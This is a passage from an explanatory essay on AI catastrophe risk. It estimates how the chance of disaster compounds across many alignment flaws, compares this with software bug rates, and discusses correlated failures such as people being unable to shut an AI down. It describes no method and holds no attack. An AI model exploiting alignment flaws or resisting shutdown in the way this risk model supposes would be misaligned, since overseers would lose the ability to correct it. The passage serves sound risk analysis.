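The chain covers one flaw, while a real AI system may have many, and companies keep training new systems. If each flaw independently has the 1.8% chance from the lower guess, the total risk rises quickly:

| Independent chances | Chance of catastrophe if exploitation is 99% likely | Chance of catastrophe if exploitation is 1% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.02% |
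| 10 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 59% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 83% | 1.8% |
| 200 | 97% | 3.5% |

The exploitation rate matters most here. With 100 chances, it makes the difference between a risk of under 2% and one of 83%. Someone who expects many dangerous flaws can therefore be nearly certain of a catastrophe without assuming that any single flaw is likely to cause one.

Nobody knows how many flaws an AI system's alignment has. In software, careful work can greatly reduce the number of bugs. Williams-King and colleagues cite 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines for ordinary professional code, and 0.01 for a critical NASA program of 400,000 lines. A program that long would have 6,000 to 20,000 bugs at the ordinary rate and about four at NASA's, but NASA spends around $30 million a year on its program. Developers can't yet inspect a model's values line by line, so it's unclear whether similar spending would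 reduce alignment flaws as much.

As with software flaws, the chances are unlikely to be independent. Whether anyone can undo the damage may depend on something all the flaws share, such as whether people can still shut the AI down. If there is a 30% chance that they can't, and this is true for either every flaw or none, the risk can't exceed 30%, even with 200 flaws.

Repairs can also reduce the risk over time. If developers learn from each failure and the 1.8% chance halves after every 20 flaws or new systems, the total risk would level off at about 51% instead of approaching 100%. But developers would have to notice the early failures while they can still correct them, and remove dangerous flaws at least as fast as new capabilities create them.
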